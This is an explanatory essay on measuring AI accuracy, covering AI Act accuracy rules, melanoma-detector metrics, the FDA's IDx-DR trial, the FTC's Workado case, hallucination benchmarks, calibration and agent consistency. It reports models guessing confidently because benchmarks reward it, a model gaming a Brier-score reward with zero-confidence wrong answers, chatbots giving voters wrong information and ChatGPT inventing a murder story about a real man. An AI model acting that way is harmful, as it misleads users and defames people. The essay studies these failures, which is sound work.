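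Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) begin *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* with a real skin-cancer app that has a claimed accuracy of 99.8 percent. They point out that a program that always answers "no" could score about as well. The news headline they cite uses the figure for "ruling out cancer", so it may be the negative predictive value (the share of "no" answers that are correct) rather than statistical accuracy. Their criticism holds either way, because the program that always answers "no" scores 99.8 percent on both measures.

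### What the AI Act means by accuracy

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, and the European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The Act does not define accuracy or set a numerical minimum for it.

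The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which commissions the harmonised standards, defines accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The Commission warns standard-writers not to confuse this with statistical accuracy, which it calls one of several possible metrics. The program that always answers "no" therefore has a statistical accuracy of 99.8 percent but virtually no accuracy under the Commission's definition, because its task is to find melanomas and it finds none.

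The Commission addressed its request to standards bodies, so the definition does not bind courts. But Article 15 refers to "accuracy metrics" in the plural, which suggests that accuracy is not a single metric.

The legal meaning of accuracy is also wider than the engineering one. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, contrasts the Commission's definition with an international standard that defines accuracy as the closeness of results to true values. The Commission's definition could also cover how complete an output is or how long it takes. A car's warning system that correctly identifies a pedestrian two seconds too late could therefore be legally inaccurate even though it meets the engineering definition. Schnurr proposes that providers count as accuracy whichever aspects of performance affect the risks, so speed would matter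 in a connected car but not where a slow answer harms nobody.

Providers must also document how they measured accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the technical documentation must include the metrics, the reasons they suit the system, and dated, signed test reports. It must also give the expected overall accuracy and the accuracy for specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. The provider of a detector that does much worse on dark skin would therefore have to report that lower accuracy as well as the average.

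None of this tells the provider which metrics to use or what score is enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide that decision into four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them against each other, measuring them on representative data and setting an acceptable level. They call all four "techno-normative", meaning that each technical step involves a judgement about which harms are acceptable. This is plainly true of some choices but only partly true of others.

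### What is a missed melanoma worth?

Statistical accuracy counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary referral as equally bad. Hardly anyone thinks they are, so a tester might count each miss as U times as bad as a false alarm. The total penalty is then 200U for the always-"no" program and 20U + 4,990 for the detector, so the detector is better if U is more than about 28. Someone who thought a missed melanoma was only 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral should prefer the always-"no" program. That would be a strange opinion, but testing the software couldn't show it was wrong, because U is a judgment about how bad each error is.

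Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that the weight U is controversial, since using it assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. This is a serious ethical objection, but the clinic still has to make the comparison, because any cut-off it uses will miss some melanomas in order to avoid some false alarms.

Metrics that combine several results have a built-in weighting that is often far from obvious. For each metric, the table gives the number of additional false alarms that would cancel out the improvement in score if the detector found one more melanoma.

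| Metric | False alarms that cancel out one more melanoma found |
|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | 1 |
| F1 | 29 |
| F-score with β = 2 | 32 |
| Balanced accuracy | 499 |

The figure for balanced accuracy is so high because there are 499 times as many people without melanoma as with it. If the developer lowers the detector's cut-off so that recall rises to 95 percent and specificity falls to 90 percent, balanced accuracy is still 92.5 percent. The AUROC doesn't change either, because the model is the same. But the detector now finds 10 more melanomas and refers 4,990 more people who don't have one.

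The F-score is harder to interpret. Doubling β from 1 to 2 gives recall more weight, but here it raises the exchange rate only from 29 to 32. The rate also changes with the detector's performance. At an F1 of 0.9, one more detected melanoma would offset about one false alarm. For this reason, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that an auditor would struggle to infer the developer's priorities from an F-score. Reporting precision and recall separately is more transparent, though the developer then has to weigh them against each other when setting a minimum for each. Annex IV explicitly requires separate figures for groups of people, but not for different kinds of error.

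So the first two choices involve large value judgements, but that does not make every choice equally good. Once a clinic has said that it wants to find melanomas, it is a mistake to pick the program by its statistical accuracy.

### Measuring on the right people

A detector's precision depends on the proportion of melanomas in the test set. Suppose testers try the same detector on 1,000 melanomas and 1,000 harmless moles. It finds 900 of the melanomas and raises 50 false alarms, so its precision is 95 percent. In the population of 100,000, its precision was 3.5 percent. Recall and specificity are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the proportion of melanomas. A provider who advertised the 95 percent figure would mislead the clinic, even though the figure is accurate for the test set.

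Recall can change too, if the melanomas in the test differ from those the clinic will see. The test images might come from people with lighter skin, from a better camera or from cases that were easy to diagnose. Developers commonly use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in each part of the data. Doing this for sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis at once takes a very large dataset. With a smaller one, the test set may have the right share of women and the right share of dark-skinned people but hardly any dark-skinned women.

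Results for small groups are also less precise. If the detector finds 180 of 200 melanomas, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall runs from about 85 to 94 percent. If 10 of those melanomas were on dark-skinned women and the detector found 9, the interval for that group would run from about 56 to nearly 100 percent. Testers often estimate such intervals by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws many new test sets at random from the existing one and records how much the score varies. Bootstrapping measures how much the score depends on which cases happened to be in the test set, but not how the detector would do with photographs from a camera that wasn't used for the test set.

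The claim about value judgements is weakest for the choice of data. Once the provider has specified who will use the detector and how, whether a sample represents those people is a factual question that a statistician can often check. Putting photographs of the same patient in both the training data and the test set is an error whatever one's values. Deciding which groups should have enough photographs for a reliable accuracy figure of their own does require a value judgement, because collecting those photographs costs money.

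### How good is good enough?

The detector should perform at least as well as whoever does the job now, but as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, that standard depends on which job it takes over. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should do better than dermatologists. If it supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower standard may be enough. The standard also depends on whether the detector is compared with an average doctor or the best one.

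Schnurr proposes that a high-risk system should generally be at least as accurate as the average human doing the task, or as an ordinary technical system if one is in common use and does better than people. Other AI systems would raise this minimum only after their accuracy had been established for a reasonable time and was no longer exceptional. A provider could still sell a less accurate system by proving that its benefits outweighed the risks.

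The rule fits the AI Act's *Recital 74*, which ties the appropriate level of accuracy to a system's intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The European Commission likewise told the standards bodies that "state of the art" means accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. Amazon, Microsoft, Mozilla and two national regulators supported the project behind Schnurr's paper. Large providers have reason to like requirements that tighten slowly, but that isn't an argument against the rule, which would at least give a regulator a starting point.

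But the rule "at least as accurate as a human" can't be applied until someone has chosen a metric. Suppose dermatologists examining the same 100,000 people would find 160 of the melanomas and refer 1,996 people without one. The detector finds 20 more melanomas but raises 2,994 more false alarms. The dermatologists have higher statistical accuracy (98 percent against 95), while the detector has higher recall (90 percent against 80).

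### Should providers make these choices?

There is a good case for letting providers choose the metrics and thresholds. The high-risk category includes melanoma detectors and programs that sort job applications, and no one metric suits both. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues worry about hidden judgements, but still conclude that prescribed metrics or uniform thresholds "cannot work" across such a range. Schnurr argues that requirements which are too strict would keep useful systems off the market, while specific but lenient ones would fail to protect people. The provider also knows the product best, and a threshold written into law in 2026 might be far too low by 2030.

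Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to accuracy that lets providers select the metrics that suit their own system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European harmonised standard on accuracy, still in preparation, to regulate mainly procedure.

However, the provider earns money from each sale, while patients suffer the harm from missed cancers. Most providers of high-risk systems are allowed to assess their own compliance, although a melanoma detector would probably need an outside assessor. Some providers may also know less than the argument assumes. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a system for screening job applicants. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they warn that a firm building such a system on another company's language model may be unable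 to get the technical information it needs to show compliance.

The variety of high-risk systems is a reason against setting a single accuracy threshold for all of them, but not against setting one for a particular kind of product. Schnurr recommends more specific standards for individual fields. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has judged an AI product against a product-specific threshold.

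### Goals set before the trial: IDx-DR

IDx-DR is a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. It tells the clinic whether to refer the patient, and no doctor has to interpret the images. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. The agency's decision summary, republished by the medical-software firm Innolitics as *IDx-DR*, lists the trial's performance goals as 85.0 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity.

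The company enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary-care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never done so before and received four hours of training, so they were similar to the program's intended users. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded other, more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the program's results. The analysis covered the 819 patients who had usable results from both the program and the reading centre.

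| | Program detected disease | Program did not detect disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease (198 patients) | 173 | 25 |
| No disease (621 patients) | 65 | 556 |

Sensitivity was therefore 87.4 percent and specificity 89.5 percent, and the program met both goals. Its precision was 73 percent, but the company had sought out some patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, which made the disease more common in the trial. In a clinic where 10 percent of patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 48 percent.

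Whether the program met the goals depends on how one analyzes the results. The confidence interval for sensitivity started at 81.9 percent, so the trial did not establish that the true figure was above 85. Another 38 patients got no result because the program judged their images too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. If those 10 are counted as missed, the program found 173 of 208 patients with the disease, or 83 percent, which is below the goal. Leaving them out is defensible, because the instructions tell clinics to retest or refer such patients, and a patient without a result is less likely to go home reassured. In the worst case included in the FDA's summary, all 35 patients without a completed specialist grading would have had the disease, and sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent.

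The program did, however, find every patient with more advanced retinopathy (level 43 or higher on the specialists' scale). The sensitivity figure doesn't reflect this because it counts mild and severe cases equally.

The FDA said it could tolerate the remaining errors because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch what an earlier one missed, and because a false alarm leads to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want providers to document judgements about harm like these. According to the summary, the goals also reflected non-medical factors, namely regulatory requirements and the number of patients the company expected to enrol.

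Setting a numerical target before testing still involves a value judgement, but it fixes that judgement before the results are known. A company that has committed itself to 85 percent sensitivity can't decide after disappointing results that specificity was what mattered. The AI Act requires providers to justify their metrics, but a justification written after the test can be fitted to the results.

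### What the FDA asks of later devices

The authorisation created a new device type, retinal diagnostic software, with requirements that apply to later products of the same type. Applicants must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, each with a confidence interval. They must test the device under the conditions in which clinics will use it and measure how much the results vary with the user and the camera. They may not treat several images from one patient as independent evidence without good reason. They also need a protocol that specifies what level of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The label must summarise the trial, including who took part.

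These rules are far more specific about measurement than Article 15, but they set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The 85.0 and 82.5 percent figures were goals for one trial. The general rule prescribes the metrics, and the FDA decides what level is acceptable when it reviews each product.

An updated product can be compared with its predecessor. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records that the FDA cleared a new version of IDx-DR in June 2022 because it was substantially equivalent to an earlier one. The new version had a sensitivity of 87.7 percent and a specificity of 90.1 percent on data from the original trial. Reusing the data spares the company another trial and makes the two versions easy to compare. But it provides no evidence about newer patients, and a developer who already knows how the old version did on a set of images may tune the new version to them.

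### When the stated accuracy is false

Ordinary consumer law also applies when a seller overstates a product's accuracy, whether or not the product is high-risk. In April 2025, the FTC (Federal Trade Commission), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, brought such a case against Workado, which sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate, but according to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose content found an accuracy of 53 percent.

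The gap arose because Workado applied an accuracy figure for one kind of text to all kinds. The company claimed an accuracy of over 98 percent "across all types of text", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). But the consumer group Truth in Advertising reported in *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025) that the underlying model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had not built the model, and the FTC alleged that the company never tested whether it worked as well on the marketing copy and other everyday writing that customers submitted.

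Even the 53 percent is ambiguous. The FTC called it an accuracy rate and compared the tool to a coin toss. Truth in Advertising described the complaint's exact figure, 53.2 percent, as the share of AI-generated text that the tool correctly identified, which would make it recall. The difference matters to students because recall does not count false accusations. A tool that catches 53 percent of AI-written essays is much better than a coin toss if it never flags an honest student, but not if it also flags half of them. Neither reading supports the advertised 98 percent.

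Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file yearly compliance reports, the FTC announced. The order sets no minimum accuracy, so Workado may keep selling a tool that is right 53 percent of the time if it doesn't claim higher accuracy.

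## False statements and whether a system knows when it is wrong

An accuracy figure does not show which of a system's answers are wrong. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent answers 1,000 questions about returns and gets 50 wrong. If it adds "I'm not sure, please check with our staff" to 45 of the wrong answers and to few of the correct ones, most customers who get a wrong answer have a reason to check it. If it states all 1,000 answers with equal confidence, those customers have no such reason. The error rate is 5 percent in both cases, so testers have to measure separately how often a system is wrong and whether it expresses less confidence when it is.

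A hallucination is a false statement that a system makes with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Some researchers use the word for any false information that a model outputs, as Horokh and Rizzo (2026) do in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. By this broader definition, the shop's agent hallucinated 50 times in each version. By the narrower one, which better fits cases such as invented citations in court filings, it hallucinated 5 times in the first version and 50 times in the second.

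### Scoring right, wrong and declined answers

Factual benchmarks ask short questions with a single correct answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, had 4,326 questions, but some of its reference answers were wrong and many questions were near-duplicates (119 asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded). *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) addressed these problems and cut the set to 1,000 questions. Models answer from memory, without searching the web, and a grading program marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

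The final score, an F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that attempts all 1,000 questions and gets 550 right scores 55, while one that attempts 600 and gets 500 right scores 62.5, because 83 percent of its attempts were right.

Guessing can still often raise a model's score under this rule. With c right answers and A attempts on N questions, F1 equals 2c / (N + A), so one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led in 2025 with a score of 55.6, would have gained by guessing whenever its answer had more than about a 28 percent chance of being right.

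A newer test, *AA-Omniscience*, penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote it for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and a declined or partly correct one scores 0. The index is the average score multiplied by 100. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but does not mention the size of the penalty.

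The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined. In November 2025, GPT-5 got 39 percent of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, so it was wrong on about 49 percent of all questions (0.81 × 61). Its index was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36 percent right but was wrong on only about 31 percent, and it had the highest index, 4.8.

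Scores have improved greatly since then. In April 2026 the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard was 17 percent, according to Artificial Analysis. Version 1.1 of the test, released in October, removed questions that had become too easy. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model had the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45 percent of the new set correctly. Voss describes the model as hallucinating on 4.2 percent of factual questions, but the benchmark calculates the rate only over questions a model did not answer correctly. Those were at most 55 percent of the set, so the model hallucinated on at most about 2.3 percent of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on accuracy in November and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

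A model that knows almost nothing can also have a low hallucination rate. In June 2026 MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, presumably because it declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. The index has a similar weakness. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new language model, therefore reports the shares of right, wrong and declined answers separately.

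All of these tests use short questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, leaves open whether a model that scores higher on such tests also makes fewer false claims in long answers.

### Does scoring reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, explain hallucination in two steps. A version of the argument later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

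The first step concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not. If a birthday appears in the text only once, or never, the model has little information about it, yet it has learned that sentences about birthdays contain dates. The paper proves that, for facts without a pattern, the error rate of a well-calibrated pretrained model is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20 percent of them wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

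Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", and the second step explains why it often doesn't. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for declining, and the tenth could score "I don't know" below an answer containing a hallucination. This gives developers who want to top the leaderboards a reason to build models that guess.

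Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points from answering. That is above zero only if p is more than 0.75. On 100 questions where the model is 60 percent sure, guessing would earn 60 points under the usual scoring but lose 60 under this one (60 right, minus 3 × 40). More generally, a penalty of t / (1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above confidence t. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a 75 percent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

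The arithmetic is sound, but critics have more reason to question how much of the problem it explains. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts that benchmarks reward guessing but points out that changing their scoring directly affects training only when a benchmark is also used as training data. The incentive to guess is also weaker on open questions. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average, while one at a birthday earns 0.003. Kalai and colleagues could reply that developers choose which version of a model to release partly by its benchmark scores, so scoring can affect models that were never trained on the benchmark.

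Human ratings are another possible cause. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. If so, training would still reward confident guessing even if every leaderboard were fixed. This is compatible with the theory, which also attributes the problem to incentives, but it weakens the claim that rescoring benchmarks is the main remedy.

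Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues answer that one could easily build a model that never hallucinates, by giving it a database and a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims can be right, because a model that declines to answer fails to match the truth without stating a falsehood.

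The penalty for a wrong answer is also hard to choose, because a wrong drug dose can kill someone while a wrong birthday in a pub quiz is harmless. Kalai and colleagues concede that a benchmark cannot reflect every use, but argue that the exact penalty matters less if the model is told what it is, because a good model can then adjust to any threshold. They also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories for a long answer such as a biography, which may contain one false claim or twenty.

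Evidence from training suggests that incentives matter. Beam's developers used about 3 percent of one training stage to teach the model to answer factual questions only when it knew the answer. They report that it learned to decline selectively rather than simply refusing more questions of every kind.

### Calibrated confidence and useful confidence

Many systems can express their confidence as a number. The skin-cancer detector gives a score, and a language model can write "70 percent sure" after an answer. Such a system is calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies, so that 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right.

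Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system falls short of this. Testers group its answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. For each answer, the Brier score takes 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, subtracts the stated confidence and squares the result. It then averages these squares over all answers. Lower is better for both measures.

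Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Testers measure it with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 70 percent. System B gives 60 answers a confidence of 90 percent, and 54 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 40 percent, and 16 of them are right. System C gives its right answers a confidence of 95 percent and its wrong answers 85 percent.

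| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| System B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| System C | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so users can't rely on it to decide which answers to check. System C is badly overconfident, but a user who has learned which confidence levels accompany its errors can pick out every mistake. The Brier score combines calibration with how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is why A and C get almost the same score although A does well only on the first and C only on the second.

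A system that is almost always wrong can still have a good calibration score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared ways of training a language model to state its confidence. Training on the Brier score alone lowered the ECE to 0.009, but the model then got only about 0.6 percent of its answers right, probably because it could avoid any Brier penalty by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Another reward produced 72 percent accuracy with an ECE of 0.06. Rewarding only right answers, as most benchmarks do, raised accuracy from 31 to 44 percent but lowered the ECE only from 0.53 to 0.46.

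The confidence of large language models gives some indication of when they are likely to be wrong. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after the later training that turned it into an assistant.

### Handing over doubtful cases

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person or another system. Testers report coverage, which is the share of cases the system answers, and its accuracy on those cases. With a threshold of 50 percent, System B answers 60 of its 100 questions and gets 90 percent of those right. System A can answer either everything, at 70 percent accuracy, or nothing. With a threshold of 90 percent, System C answers 70 questions and gets all of them right.

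Calibration matters when someone sets the confidence threshold in advance. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, so a system should answer only when it is more than 75 percent confident. System A then declines every question and scores 0. System B answers the 60 questions it is confident about and scores 36 (54 − 3 × 6). System C states 85 percent confidence even when it is wrong, so it answers all 100 questions and scores −20 (70 − 3 × 30). System C's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but a tester could use this only after finding out that 75 percent is the wrong cut-off for it.

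*Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a study of how well models remember images and video, tests whether models adjust their willingness to answer to the stated scoring rule. One version of each prompt awards 3 points for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 25 percent. The other version awards 1 point and deducts 4, which raises the threshold to 80 percent. If a model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, it should drop mainly wrong ones when the penalty rises, so the study compares the accuracy of the answers it keeps with that of the answers it drops. The study also counts responses that are badly formatted or run out of space as declined, so some of the apparent caution may be malfunction.

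With selective prediction, the detector could send unclear photographs to a dermatologist. The clinic would then need to know both how many cases the dermatologist receives and how accurate the detector is on the rest. A provider could advertise 99 percent accuracy for a detector that refers half its patients to the dermatologist, including nearly all the difficult cases.

### Seven chatbots on how to vote

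*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises a test of how often chatbots and AI search tools gave wrong answers about elections, where errors can cause people to lose their vote. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to test ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The testers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them word for word. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers covering 63 close races.

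In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1 percent of answers contained at least one clear factual error.

The products differed so widely that the overall rate of 14 percent describes hardly any of them. According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four were wrong about 7 percent of the time on average.

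NPR reported the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web interface. If that is correct, it answers most of Anthropic's objection. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

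The percentage also depends on what counts as a bad answer. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study that counted incomplete answers as bad and found problems in nearly a third of responses. In Gardner's test, 32 percent of the Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. A voter who gets no answer goes without the information but at least knows to look elsewhere. None of these rates shows whether the wrong answers came with a warning, so they don't measure whether voters could tell an answer was wrong.

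### When the false statement is about a person

European data-protection law has an accuracy rule much older than the AI Act's. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation responsible must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can also demand that untruths about them be corrected, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* explains.

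Under the AI Act, accuracy is how well a system does its job over many cases, and some errors are acceptable. The GDPR's accuracy rule applies to each fact about each person. A chatbot that correctly describes 999,000 people out of a million is 99.9 percent accurate, but each of the other 1,000 can still complain. The two meanings also treat a non-answer differently. A chatbot that says it has never heard of someone loses a mark on most benchmarks, but it has stated nothing false about that person. The GDPR requires only reasonable steps, taking into account what the data are for, so a company might cite a low error rate as evidence that its steps were reasonable.

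The Austrian data-protection group noyb has used this rule against OpenAI twice. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth, the kind of fact that Kalai and colleagues expect models to invent. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data. A language model has no single entry for a birthday that a company could overwrite, as it could in a customer database.

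noyb (2025) filed the second complaint with Norway's data-protection authority on 20 March 2025, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence, Fortune (2025) reported. The crimes and the sentence were invented, but the answer mixed them with real details of his life. The complaint also challenged OpenAI's reliance on a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

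The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. noyb said that other accounts had produced it too, but did not share the evidence. An error this rare would barely change a benchmark score, but Holmen was concerned that someone might read the story and believe it.

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI said the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that online search had since made the product more accurate. noyb agreed that ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story about Holmen and linked the change to the new search function. No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on either complaint.

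## Consistency: whether a system succeeds every time

A system is consistent if it gets the same result each time it runs the same task under the same conditions. The skin-cancer detector normally gives the same photograph the same score. Language models often answer the same question differently, because they usually choose each word partly at random. The Decoder could not get ChatGPT to repeat the murder story about Holmen. The refund agent might approve a return in the morning and refuse an identical one in the afternoon.

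### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each handle 50 percent of a shop's test cases correctly. Agent A always succeeds on the same half and always fails on the rest. Agent B has a 50 percent chance of success on every case. Their average accuracy is the same, so testers have to run each case several times to tell them apart.

Evaluators who run an agent k times on each case can report pass@k, the share of cases on which it succeeds at least once, and pass^k, the share on which it succeeds every time. If the runs are independent and the agent's chance of success on a case is p, its chance of succeeding at least once on that case is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and its chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. Averaging these probabilities over all cases gives the expected pass@k and pass^k.

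| Runs per case (k) | Agent A, both measures | Agent B, pass@k | Agent B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 8 | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

pass@k suits work that someone can check cheaply, such as a mathematical proof. pass^k suits the refund agent, which sends money without anyone checking.

If every customer writes in once, though, both agents fail half of them. Agent A is still easier to manage, because the shop can find out which cases it gets wrong, send those to staff and leave the rest to the agent. With Agent B, the shop would have to check every case and also explain to two customers with identical returns why only one got a refund.

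Repetition can sometimes correct inconsistent failures. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of reaching the right decision on a case, and its runs are independent, the majority decision from five runs is right 94 percent of the time. Repetition does not help Agent A, which makes the same mistake on every run.

A low pass^k can come from inconsistency or from a lack of capability. An agent that solves the same 40 percent of cases every time has a pass^8 of 40 percent. An agent with a 90 percent chance of solving each case has a pass^8 of 43 percent. The scores are almost equal, although the first agent is perfectly consistent and the second can solve far more cases.

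### A score for consistency alone

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure consistency separately from accuracy. They run each task several times, calculate the share of runs that succeed (p̂) and average the following over all T tasks:

Outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. With five runs, a task scores 0.36 for one or four successes and 0.04 for two or three. Agent A therefore scores 1, as does an agent that fails every task every time. Agent B would score close to 0 if testers ran each task thousands of times. With only five runs, chance produces some lopsided results, so Agent B would score about 0.2 on average. An early preprint of the paper misstated the calculation, and the researchers corrected it after readers noticed.

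Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics in the paper, which treats reliability as a broader property with four dimensions. The researchers looked for concerns that recur across aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other industries where failures can kill people.

| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs go the same way | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
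| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Faulty tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence shows when it will fail | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance, severity of harm |

### What improved in two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of tau-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files or run code. From the airline part of tau-bench, they used only the 26 tasks without known errors.

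Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the hardware and the load on the servers. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random 20 percent of the time. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

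Newer models were much more accurate, but overall reliability rose only moderately on tau-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The dimensions also improved unevenly:

- Calibration and safety improved noticeably. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, and they broke fewer rules.
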